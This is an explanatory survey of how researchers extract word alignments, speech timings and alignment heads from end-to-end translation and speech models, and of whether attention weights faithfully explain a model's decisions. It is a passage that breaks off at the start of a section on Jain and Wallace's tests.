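# Recovering pipeline-like intermediate structure from end-to-end models

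## What engineered pipelines showed and end-to-end models do not

Until the mid-2010s, engineers built most language software as pipelines of separate stages, each of which passed a readable output to the next. A translation system, for example, first produced an alignment, which matched words with their translations, and a text-analysis system labelled the nouns and verbs before it parsed the sentence. An end-to-end model replaces these stages with one neural network that learns from examples of inputs and final outputs and does not have to produce an alignment or a parse along the way. Researchers have since tried to extract such intermediate outputs from trained networks. Recovered structure is an alignment, tree, label or step extracted from a model that was not designed to report one. How far it can replace the old intermediate outputs depends on what those outputs were useful for.

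### A sentence through phrase-based translation

A statistical machine translation system learns from a large collection of human translations to find the most probable English translation of a foreign sentence. IBM researchers pioneered the approach around 1990, and phrase-based systems followed in the early 2000s. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compares several ways to build a phrase-based system, and the open-source toolkit Moses later became the standard implementation. *Moses Statistical Machine Translation System User Manual and Code Guide* (Koehn, 2022) runs a toy model on the German sentence *das ist ein kleines haus*, "this is a small house".

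The pipeline starts from word alignment. A program called GIZA++ estimates which words correspond in pairs of translated sentences, without training on hand-made links. For this pair it should find five links: *das* with "this", *ist* with "is", and so on to *haus* with "house". Anyone who knows both languages can check them. GIZA++ can link a foreign word to at most one English word, so Koehn and colleagues ran it in both directions. They kept the links that both runs found, then added some that only one run had found, starting with those next to links already kept.

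From the links the system collects phrase pairs. A phrase here is any run of words, and a pair qualifies if its words have links only to each other. *Das ist* with "this is" passes. *Das ist* with "this" alone fails, because *ist* has a link to a word outside the pair. The probability of a foreign phrase $f$ given an English phrase $e$ is a relative frequency:

$$\phi(f \mid e) = \frac{\text{count}(f, e)}{\sum_{f'} \text{count}(f', e)}$$

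The pairs and their probabilities go into the phrase table, which is a text file. In the toy model, the line for *das ist* and "this is" has the value 0.8. Tables learned from real data are noisier. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, prints an excerpt for the German *Europa* in which "Europe" has 0.887, "European" 0.054 and "we" 0.002. A developer can delete an unwanted entry, such as the last one.

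People could read the phrase table, but most of its entries were not grammatical units. From 320,000 sentence pairs, Koehn and colleagues obtained more than three million distinct phrase pairs, and the method allows phrases such as "house the". When they kept only the phrases that formed complete units in a parse tree, they lost more than 80% of the table and the translations got worse. One of the lost phrases was *es gibt*, literally "it gives", which means "there is" and is not a grammatical unit in either language.

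The last stage is the search. Moses looks up every run of words in the input, finds 12 translation options, and builds English sentences from left to right, one phrase at a time. It creates 453 partial translations on the way and discards 272 of them early as too weak. Each candidate has a score, a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \log \phi + w_2 \log \text{LM} + w_3 D + w_4 W$$

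LM is the language model's probability for the English word sequence, $D$ is a penalty for reordering, and $W$ is a term for length. "This is a small house" has the highest score, −28.92, of which −27.09 comes from the language model and −1.83 from the phrase table. With one option turned on, Moses also prints the positions of the German words that each English phrase translates. For example, "this is" comes from words 0 to 1, and "a" comes from word 2.

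These numbers make mistakes traceable. For *ein haus ist das* the toy model gives "a house is the". Koehn shows that the reordering penalty causes this error, since setting its weight to zero changes the output to "this is a house". In *Open Source Statistical Machine Translation* (2012), Koehn and Hoang present analysis screens that list unknown words, draw the phrase alignment of a finished translation, and show the training sentences where an input phrase occurred, with its translations.

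People could reliably read what one stage passed to the next, but the inside of a stage could still be opaque. Li quotes Zhao and Gildea's remark that IBM Model 4, one of the alignment models behind GIZA++, is so complex that researchers treat it as a black box.

### A sentence through the language pipeline

Software that analysed text worked in the same way. Stanford CoreNLP, a toolkit from Stanford University, runs a sequence of programs called annotators, and each one stores its result (the tags, the parse, the names) under its own key in a shared record. Take the sentence "The bank hired Anna Weber in Berlin because she speaks Polish." The classical stages, including semantic role labelling, which often came from a separate tool, would add roughly this:

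| Stage | What it adds | A mistake that a reader could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | "bank" noun, "hired" verb, "Polish" noun | "Polish" as a verb |
| Parse | "bank" is the subject of "hired", "Weber" its object; "in Berlin" depends on "hired" | "in Berlin" attached to "Weber" |
| Named entities | "Anna Weber" person, "Berlin" place | "Weber" as a company |
| Semantic roles | hirer: the bank; person hired: Anna Weber; place: Berlin | no place for the hiring |
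| Coreference | "she" refers to Anna Weber | "she" refers to the bank |

Errors passed from one stage to the next. If the parser attached "in Berlin" to "Weber", the role labeller could easily miss where the hiring took place. But a developer could print the record after each stage and see the same parse tree that the role labeller received. They could then find the first wrong entry, replace it and rerun the later stages.

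### An unseen verb

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares a phrase-based system with a neural one on German–English news, where both scored 34.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The verb in one test phrase, *die Polizei ihn einkesselte* ("the police closed in on him"), did not occur in the training data. The phrase-based system had no entry for the verb and left it untranslated, producing "police einkesselte him", while the neural system produced "police stabbed him".

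A reader who knows no German can see the gap in the phrase-based output. The neural output reads well, and only a comparison with the source shows that the system invented the stabbing. The neural system was still more accurate on unseen words, translating 60.1% correctly against 53.2% for the phrase-based system. It translated *choreographiertes* ("choreographed"), which the phrase-based system left in German. But it also dropped more words, an estimated 3,769 of 64,379, against 2,274 for the phrase-based system.

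Failures in phrase-based systems were not always obvious either. Koehn and Knowles also trained systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. Given *Schaue um dich herum* ("look around you"), a phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", an obvious failure, while a neural system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused". But the phrase-based system trained on the Koran produced "And you see", which is fluent and wrong. Leftover German was a common sign of failure, but a translation without it could still be wrong. In neural output, even leftover source words are ambiguous, because Knowles and Koehn found that neural systems learn to copy words partly from context, and in some contexts copy words that they have already learned to translate.

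The two designs also differed in how users could correct translations. Users of phrase-based systems could mark up a source word with a fixed translation. *Guiding Neural Machine Translation Decoding* describes neural systems as harder to interpret and influence, and adds a mechanism that lets a neural decoder follow such markup, with good results on two tasks. This gives users back some control but does not explain why the system chose "stabbed", an answer Koehn and Knowles describe as "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

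### Hidden states, layers and attention

A neural translation system first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. The system in the test above cut *einkesselte* into *ein*, *kes*, *sel* and *te*. Such a system then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to improve the final output, and the hidden states take whatever form helps do that.

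Most neural translators have two parts. The encoder computes hidden states for the source sentence $x$, and the decoder produces the translation $y$ one token at a time. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, writes the probability of the whole translation as a product over its $J$ tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Early encoders squeezed the entire source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and long sentences suffered. In 2015 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention as the remedy. Their model keeps a hidden state for every source token and computes a fresh mixture of them for each output token. In its simplest form, with decoder state $s$ and source hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, attention takes three steps:

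$$e_i = s \cdot h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

The scores $e_i$ measure how well each source state matches the decoder state. The softmax turns them into attention weights $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The model uses the weighted sum $c$ to predict the next token. Other versions compute the score differently; Bahdanau and his co-authors used a small neural network instead of the dot product.

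Suppose the source is *sie liest Bücher* ("she reads books"), the decoder is about to produce "reads", and the vectors have only two entries. Let $s = (1, 1)$, with $(1, 0)$ for *sie*, $(1, 2)$ for *liest* and $(-1, 1)$ for *Bücher*. The scores are 1, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 20.086 and 1, which add up to 23.804, so the weights are 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. The mixture is

$$c = 0.114\,(1, 0) + 0.844\,(1, 2) + 0.042\,(-1, 1) \approx (0.92, 1.73),$$

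close to the vector for *liest*. It is tempting to read the 0.844 as a link between "reads" and *liest*, and researchers soon tried attention weights as a stand-in for word alignment. But the weight applies to a hidden state, and the encoder has already mixed information from the whole sentence into each one. The vector at *liest* may carry a good deal about *sie*.

The number of sets of attention weights depends on the architecture. A recurrent network, which Bahdanau and colleagues used, processes a sentence token by token and carries a state from each position to the next. With one attention layer between encoder and decoder, it produces one table of weights per translation, with a row for each output token and a column for each source token. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the recurrence and uses attention within the source sentence, within the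 translation so far, and between the two. Each layer also runs several attention heads in parallel, usually eight, each with its own learned transformations of the vectors. A transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight heads therefore computes 144 tables for one sentence, 48 of them between source and translation. Stahlberg observes that it is no longer obvious how to derive a single table from them. GPT-type large language models are also transformers, but they have one stack of layers instead of an encoder and a decoder.

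Anyone with access to the network's weights can print every hidden state and attention weight, which is more than the Moses translation system printed. But the printout has no labels, and any label a researcher adds is a hypothesis about the model.

### Decodable, used, complete

When an end-to-end model translates the sentence about Anna Weber, a researcher might be able to predict from its hidden states that "in Berlin" depends on "hired". This finding could support any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

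The weakest claim is that the structure is decodable, meaning that a second, usually small model (a probe) can predict it from the hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model uses the structure, so that changing it while holding everything else fixed would change the output. The strongest claim is that the structure is complete, meaning that it accounts for everything in the hidden states that the model uses in the decision. Write $h$ for the hidden states, $z(h)$ for the structure in them and $f(h)$ for the output. Completeness requires $f(h) = f(h')$ whenever $z(h) = z(h')$.

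Decoding a relation from a model's hidden states does not show that any later layer uses it. Hidden states carry information about which words are in the sentence, so a probe might predict from "hired" and "Berlin" alone that the two probably belong together. Even if the model does use the dependency, it might also rely on how often banks and Berlin occur together in its training data. These questions hardly arose in a pipeline, because the role labeller worked from the tree that the parser wrote into the record, and the parser contributed nothing else.

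In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a related distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have one property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Confusing the two properties is dangerous in legal settings, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than with no explanation.

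They therefore argue that neither human judgement nor agreement with human-provided labels can measure faithfulness, since both reward a model for matching what people expect of it. The same problem affects recovered structure, because researchers usually score an alignment or a tree by comparing it with one that a linguist drew. A high score is good evidence that the structure can be decoded from the model, but it is not by itself evidence that the model uses that structure.

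Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and every method will diverge from the model on some inputs. They propose judging faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful enough on only some inputs. The completeness of a recovered structure can likewise be judged by how much of a decision it leaves out, and on which inputs.

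## Word alignments read from attention weights

A neural translator has no word-alignment stage, but Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio presented attention as a kind of alignment when they introduced it. Li counts more than 20 uses of "alignment" in their 2015 paper and only three of "attention". The attention weights were therefore an obvious place to look for word alignments. Researchers could check the alignments they found against several hundred sentence pairs whose words annotators had linked by hand to test older aligners.

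### From weights to links

A translator left to itself may word a sentence differently from the human translation that the annotators linked. Researchers therefore usually make it process the human translation. At each step they feed in the correct next word, whatever the model would have chosen, and record the decoder's attention to the source. They then average the heads of a layer, merge pieces of words into whole words, and link each target word to the source word with the largest weight:

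$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad a(i) = \arg\max_j W_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to source word $j$ when the decoder is about to produce target word $i$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $a(i)$ is the source word linked to target word $i$.

Suppose a model with two heads is translating *sie liest Bücher* ("she reads books") and has split *Bücher* into *Büch* and *er*. Just before the model produces "books", one head gives the four source tokens weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The averages are 0.1, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25. *Liest* has the largest single average, but the two pieces of *Bücher* add up to 0.55, so "books" is linked to *Bücher*.

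The way of merging makes little difference. Koehn and Knowles add up the weights of a source word's pieces and average the rows of a target word's pieces. In *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment*, Zouhar and Pylypenko (2021) tried both the largest and the average weight among the pieces, and the error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

The rule for choosing links matters more. Taking the largest weight gives every target word a link, even if it has no counterpart in the source. In the Czech–English data that Zouhar and Pylypenko used, 12% of tokens had no counterpart. A threshold can leave such words unlinked, but researchers have to choose its value. Many also train a second translation model for the opposite direction and combine the two sets of links, as the builders of phrase-based systems did with GIZA++.

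### Alignment error rate

Annotators usually mark a link as *sure* when it is clear and as *possible* when it is open to doubt. Let $A$ be the predicted links, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, which include the sure ones. The alignment error rate is then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose a method predicts five links for a sentence that has four sure links. Three of the five are sure and a fourth is only possible, so $|A \cap S| = 3$ and $|A \cap P| = 4$. The error rate is $1 - 7/9$, or about 0.22, which papers usually print as 22%. Dropping the wrong link would lower the rate to $1 - 7/8 = 0.125$, while adding the missing sure link instead would lower it to $1 - 9/10 = 0.10$.

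The score depends on how freely the annotators marked links as possible, so methods can be safely compared only on the same test set. It also measures agreement with people, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned does not test faithfulness.

### Good translations with misplaced links

Koehn and Knowles ran one of the early tests of whether attention weights match word alignments, using recurrent translators with a single attention layer. They had no human-made alignments for the systems' own translations, so they used the statistical aligner fast_align as the reference. For each output word, they checked whether the source word with the most attention was the one fast_align had chosen.

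The attention weights and the word aligner agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five language directions, but for only 14.9% in German–English. In the German–English sentence that Koehn and Knowles print, every link appears to be off by one position, yet the translation quality was high. They knew of no intuitive explanation. They called German–English an outlier, but added that they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

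Some of the disagreement in the other five directions may come from fast_align, which makes many errors, but those errors can hardly explain the 14.9% score from German to English. The same kind of model scored 77.2% from English to German, so a developer who had checked the method only in that direction would not have known that it failed in the other. Even in the five good directions, more than a third of the total attention fell outside the links that fast_align produced.

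### Why attention drifts from the matching word

The encoder mixes context into every hidden state, so the state at the position next to the matching source word may contain enough information about that word for the decoder to translate it.

The decoder may also need information from words other than the matching one. Koehn and Knowles give the example of a verb, whose translation can depend on its subject and object. The German *einstellen* can mean "hire" or "adjust", often depending on its object. Li describes a supporting study by Ghader and Monz, which found that attention followed human alignments closely for nouns and less closely for verbs, even though the translator was more accurate on verbs. Li also summarises a transformer study that found that attention matched alignments only sometimes but largely accounted for the model's predictions.

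Attention weights are also hard to read as alignments because the decoder computes them before it has chosen the next word. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) consider two translations of a sentence that are identical up to some step and then continue with words that match different source words. The attention weights at that step are the same for both, so the usual read-out assigns both words the same link, and at least one link is wrong.

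In a transformer, different heads may point to different candidates for the next word. *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) reports that the source words with the most attention from each head were all likely to be translated next. Their average negative log-likelihood, where lower means more likely, was 5.27, compared with 5.19 for the fifth-ranked candidate word and 13.57 for a random word. Averaging the heads at that step can blend several reasonable candidates into a row of weights that is not a good alignment for any of them.

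### Choosing the layer and the step

The layers of a transformer differ greatly in how well their attention aligns words. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, averaged the heads within each of six decoder layers and scored each layer. On German–English, the first layer had an alignment error rate of 90.0% and the fifth 32.6%. The last layer was worse than the fifth, at 56.3%, and averaging all six layers gave 55.8%. Romanian–English and English–French showed the same pattern.

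Garg and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mostly build a representation of the translation so far, and the higher layers then retrieve the relevant information from the source. The last layer might use what the fifth has already retrieved.

Chen and colleagues changed the step at which they read the weights. When a decoder is about to produce word $i$, its most recent input is word $i-1$. Its hidden state, especially in the lower layers, may represent that earlier word better than the one to come. In the example above, the last input before "books" is "reads", so the attention might well fall on *liest*. Their method, Shift-Att, waits one step, until the target word has become the decoder's input:

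$$\text{usual read-out: } S_{ij} = W_{ij}, \qquad \text{Shift-Att: } S_{ij} = W_{i+1,\,j}$$

The model needs no retraining. The best layer depends on the step, as these German–English error rates show. The two columns come from separately trained systems, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

| Decoder layer | Target word is the output (Garg and colleagues) | Target word is the input (Chen and colleagues) |
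|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 81.5 |

The lower layers looked useless under the usual read-out because their attention corresponded to the previous target word, which is the decoder's input, rather than the word being predicted. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to recover a token from the decoder's hidden states. The networks identified the input token more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the output token at most 83.5% of the time. A one-word lag would also produce off-by-one links like those Koehn and Knowles found for German–English, but they used a recurrent network, so the cause may have been different.

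With the links from both directions combined, Shift-Att cut the German–English error from 28.1% to 17.9%, almost level with GIZA++ at 17.8%. On Romanian–English, its error was 23.9%, lower than the 26.0% for GIZA++. On Chinese–English, a more distant pair, it cut the error from 28.9% to 20.2%, still higher than the 18.5% for GIZA++.

Chen and colleagues chose a layer without relying on human links, which would have limited the method to well-studied languages. They trained translation models in both directions and chose the pair of layers whose links agreed best with each other. This picked the third layer in both directions, which also had the lowest error on the human links.

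Shift-Att recovers the alignment well, but the weights it uses can't be used to explain why the model chose a word. The decoder computes the weights that link "books" to *Bücher* only after "books" is already in the translation, so they can influence the next word but not the choice of "books". The weights from the previous step could have influenced that choice, but they give a worse alignment.

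The links do have practical uses, such as imposing a dictionary translation of a technical term, which requires the system to detect when it has reached that term. Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney, in *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2018), added an alignment head to a transformer for this purpose. In one of their examples, the user's dictionary changes the translation of a Chinese word from "strong" to "powerful". Chen and colleagues ran a similar test from German to English, taking the dictionary entries from the reference translations. The BLEU score was 32.3 without the dictionary, 33.7 with links from the usual read-out and 34.3 with Shift-Att.

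### Measuring how predictions change

A researcher can also find links without attention weights, by hiding one source word at a time and recording how much the probability of each target word falls. If hiding *Bücher* lowers the probability of "books" more than hiding any other word does, the researcher links the two. Unlike reading attention weights, this intervention tests what the output depends on.

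Hiding words nevertheless gives worse alignments. Chen and colleagues report an AER of 34.4% on German–English for a version that Xintong Li and co-authors published in 2019. A related method uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input word. Its best version reached 29.0%. Hiding words is also slow, because the model must process the sentence again for every source word.

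These methods can be right about the model and still have a high AER. If the choice of a German verb depends on its English object, a correct measure of dependence will link the verb to the object, and AER will count this as an error.

Word links can also be useful without showing how the model processed the sentence. Zouhar and Pylypenko gave the translator one source word and one target word at a time, as if each were a whole sentence, and used the translation probability as the score. With links from both directions intersected, this very crude method had an error of 26% on Czech–English, against 28% for attention treated in the same way. The links can't show how the model processed the full sentence because it was only given individual word pairs.

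### Training a head to align

Developers can also make a model produce alignments by design. Garg and colleagues picked one head in the fifth decoder layer and trained it to match a given set of links, while the whole model went on learning to translate. The training objective was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}} = -\frac{1}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

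where $I$ and $J$ are the lengths of the target and source sentences, $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight, and $G_{ij}$ is the desired weight, spread evenly over the source words linked to target word $i$. The alignment term is small when the head puts its attention on those words. They set $\lambda$ to 0.05, so translation dominated. The other heads were free to attend wherever it helped.

The first version took its links from the model's own fifth-layer attention and lowered the German–English error from 32.6% to 25.4%. Garg and colleagues then gave the alignment head the complete target sentence, including words the decoder had not yet produced, which lowered the error to 20.2%. Replacing the model's own links with links from GIZA++ lowered it to 16.0%, compared with 18.9% for GIZA++. Some of the improvement came from pronouns. In one sentence, the trained head correctly linked "them"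 to *Voraussetzungen* ("criteria"), a link GIZA++ had missed.

In a larger system, training an attention head on GIZA++ alignments barely changed translation quality. The BLEU score from German to English was 33.1 with and without this training, and from English to German it rose from 28.7 to 28.8. The scores show neither harm nor a clear benefit from the aligned head, and the translator may rely on its other heads. In the more accurate versions, the links come from a separate pass in which the decoder has access to future words, so they do not record the computation that produced the translation.

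The larger system also gives a reason to doubt that alignment and translation improve together. With ordinary training, its attention's alignment error on English–German was lowest after the fifth pass through the data, at 42.7%, and rose to 66.5% in the finished model.

Chen and colleagues separated the two tasks in Shift-AET, which adds a small alignment module to a trained translator, freezes the translator, and trains only the module, on links from Shift-Att. The module adds 1.4% to the number of parameters and cannot change the translations. On German–English, Shift-AET reached 15.4%, the best result in their comparison. Because the translator does not use the module's output, a Shift-AET alignment shows only that the information can be decoded from the hidden states.

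### Comparison with other aligners

The table gives error rates for the combined links from both directions, where available. All but the last three rows come from Chen and colleagues. The last three come from Li's survey, which mixes one-way and combined scores, so small differences in those rows mean little.

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast_align (statistical) | 25.7 | 12.1 | 31.8 |
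| GIZA++ (statistical) | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Attention, all layers averaged | 39.8 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Attention, best layer, usual step | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Hiding source words | 34.4 | 23.1 | 35.6 |
| Gradients | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Shift-Att | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Trained head, model's own links | 20.2 | 7.7 | 26.0 |
| Trained head, GIZA++ links | 16.0 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| Shift-AET | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.2 |
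| Multilingual model, no extra training | 18.8 | 7.6 | – |
| Multilingual model, tuned on translations | 15.0 | 4.1 | – |
| Multilingual model, trained on given links | 11.4 | 4.0 | – |

The multilingual models in the last rows are encoders trained on separate texts in many languages, without translations, rather than translation models. The simplest method, by Jalili Sabet and colleagues, runs both sentences through the encoder, compares the hidden states of their words, and links two words if each is the other's closest match. This gives 18.8% on German–English, about as good as GIZA++. Dou and Neubig improved on this result by tuning the model on pairs of translated sentences. Nagata, Chousa and Nishino treated alignment as question answering, training a model to find the matching words in the other sentence, and reached 11.4%.

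The separate aligner is the better choice for most practical purposes, such as carrying bold type or a hyperlink over to a translation. It can also show a reader which source words seem to be missing from a translation. But it would draw the same links whichever system produced the text, so it cannot show how a particular system works.

### Word timings in speech recognition

Speech recognisers raise a similar problem, but with words aligned to audio instead of a source sentence. Users often want to know when each word was spoken, for instance to place subtitles. OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper is a transformer with an encoder for audio and a decoder that writes the transcript. *Tradition or Innovation*, a 2024 comparison of alignment methods by Rousso and colleagues, notes that Whisper's architecture and training objective make meaningful token alignments hard to obtain. WhisperX,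 a popular extension, therefore takes its timings from a separate speech model, according to the same paper.

Others read the timings from Whisper's own attention. Its encoder turns the audio into a sequence of hidden states, or frames, which start 20 milliseconds apart and each cover 25 milliseconds. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) explains that the frames that get the most attention while the decoder writes a token are probably the ones in which the speaker said it. Dynamic time warping then finds the best overall match between tokens and frames, with the constraint that both must move forward in time. This constraint prevents many errors, but it can't be used to align words in translation, because word order differs between languages.

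The medium-sized Whisper has 384 heads that attend from text to audio. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) asked which of these heads track the timing of words. They scored predicted word endings by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true endings found, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 50 milliseconds of the true ending. On TIMIT, a set of recordings with phonetic transcriptions, the fixed set of heads in the official software scored 41.2. When they used the true timings to pick the single best head for each recording, the score was 76.0.

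Yeh and colleagues sharpened the timings further by feeding Whisper's finished transcript back to the decoder one letter at a time. Whisper normally writes whole words or large pieces of words, so spelling them out spread each word over more rows of the attention table. The best head then scored 90.4, close to the 91.0 of the Montreal Forced Aligner, a standard alignment tool.

No real user has the true timings, so they needed another way to pick heads. They rated each attention table by how concentrated its rows and columns are:

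$$s(A) = \sum_{k} \lVert A_{k,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_{t} \lVert A_{\cdot,t} \rVert_2$$

A row with all its weight on one frame has a norm of 1, while a row split evenly over two frames has a norm of 0.71. Averaging the ten highest-rated heads for each recording scored slightly above WhisperX on TIMIT (80.7 against 79.9) and slightly below it on AMI, a set of recorded meetings (61.9 against 63.5). The rating is a rough guide, since the top-rated head alone scored only 35.2 on TIMIT and was never the best head. Averaging all 384 heads gave 42.4.

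Yeh and colleagues found no small set of heads that aligned words reliably in every recording, and choosing heads separately for each recording worked best. The attention weights therefore contain timing information, but a few heads chosen because they worked on one set of recordings may give poor timings on another. The letter-by-letter timings, like Shift-Att's links, also come from weights that the model computed after its output words were fixed.

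### Alignment heads in large language models

A GPT-type model has no encoder and so no separate attention from translation to source. The instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and the model's attention is divided among all three. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), Pang and colleagues repeated the tests of Koehn and Knowles with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and concluded that its attention weights are unsuitable for extracting word alignments.

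Later work suggests that the answer depends on which heads one reads. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every large language model they studied. These are a small fraction of all heads, and mostly the same ones are active across language pairs. Removing them made translation much worse, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

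This is better evidence that the model uses an alignment than any error rate could be. Some doubt remains about exactly what the model uses, because removing a head removes everything it passes on, and the link may be only part of that. Other studies classify heads differently. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) traced causal effects between components and described "source heads" that concentrate on source-language tokens. *Translation Heads* (2026) separated heads that mainly determine the target language from heads that preserve the meaning. The two groups overlapped little, and disabling either one caused the corresponding kind of failure.

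*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses such heads in a simultaneous translator, which has to start translating before the speaker has finished. If it commits to a word too early, it may guess wrong, but if it waits too long, the listener falls behind. The system transcribes English speech and passes the growing transcript to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, which drafts up to 16 further tokens of the translation. The system then uses the attention heads to determine how much of the draft to release.

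To choose the heads, Fuxa and Macháček had another language model, GPT-5-mini, match words between a set of sentences and their translations. They measured how often each of Gemma's 336 heads gave the most attention to the correct source word, and kept the best eight for each language pair. During translation, the system combines these eight, smooths the result, and finds the source word with the most attention for each token of the draft. It then releases the complete words that come before the first token whose source word lies beyond what the speaker has finished saying, with a margin of one token.

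Attention from the eight heads gave the correct source word for 90.4% of tokens in English–German, against 68.5% for all 336 heads. The gains for Chinese and Italian were even larger. Yet in a full English–German run, the choice of heads made little difference. The system scored 0.879 with eight heads and 0.885 with all heads on XCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality. The average delay was 1.96 seconds with eight and 2.06 with all. This is probably because the system only uses which side of a boundary the attention peaks on, which is much easier to get right than the exact word.

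The whole system beat the organisers' baseline for German and Italian at a delay of about two seconds. For German, for example, its BLEU score was 28.8, against 22.4 for the baseline. For Chinese it scored 36.0, below the baseline's 40.9. These comparisons are between complete systems, so they do not isolate the contribution of the attention heads.

Fast software for running language models computes attention in one fused operation and never stores the full table of weights, so Fuxa and Macháček had to capture the vectors that go into the operation and recompute the rows they needed. In a set of test cases, the recomputed weights led to the same decisions as weights from a slower reference implementation.

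Most of the attention in these rows falls outside the source. On average across 78 test prompts, 9% of the draft words' attention went to source words that were already available, 8% to source words that were not yet available, 81% to the rest of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far, and 2% to the draft itself. For the words that the system released, the share on unavailable source words fell to 1%, so the rule mostly holds back words that depend on unfinished speech. The system could also require a minimum share of attention on the source, but Fuxa and Macháček left that check off in their official runs. The system's decisions in those runs therefore depended only on where the attention to the source peaked, however small its share of the total.

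## Whether attention weights explain a decision

Researchers can score a word alignment against links that annotators draw by hand between the words of two sentences, but they have no such standard for the reasons behind a model's decision. When a classifier labels a film review as negative, its attention weights rank the words of the review, and researchers often printed that ranking as a heatmap to explain the label. From 2019 to about 2022, researchers debated whether this was justified. The debate mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer, which transformers have since displaced, but the arguments apply to any model that averages hidden states by attention weight.

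### Different weights, same output

Like the early neural translators, the classifiers in the debate had a recurrent encoder and one attention layer. Their output layer turns the sum of the hidden states $h_t$, weighted by attention $\alpha_t$, into a probability, for example that the review is positive:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} \alpha_t v_t\Big), \qquad v_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

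Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The output layer in effect reduces each hidden state to a single value $v_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these values.

Many sets of attention weights give the same average. If three tokens carry the values 2, 0 and 1, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) give $0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 1$, and the weights (0, 0, 1) also give 1. A heatmap of the first set would highlight the first two tokens, while a heatmap of the second would highlight only the third. Any mixture of the two sets, such as (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), gives 1 as well. A longer text leaves far more freedom in choosing the weights, because they have to satisfy only two equations, one for summing to 1 and one for producing the right average, and an average review in the IMDb film-review dataset has 179 tokens.

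How much the attention weights can change without changing the output depends on the values they average. If the values are 10, 0 and 0, an output of 9 requires a weight of 0.9 on the first token. If all the values are nearly equal, any weights give almost the same output. A recurrent encoder can make the values more alike, because it spreads information about an important word over the hidden states of its neighbours.

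### Correlation, shuffling and substitution

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention heatmaps on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Their classifiers labelled the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) and of single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), sorted news articles and newsgroup posts by topic, detected reports of drug reactions in tweets, and identified diabetes and types of anaemia from hospital discharge summaries. Other models answered questions about CNN news articles and short artificial stories (bAbI), or predicted whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

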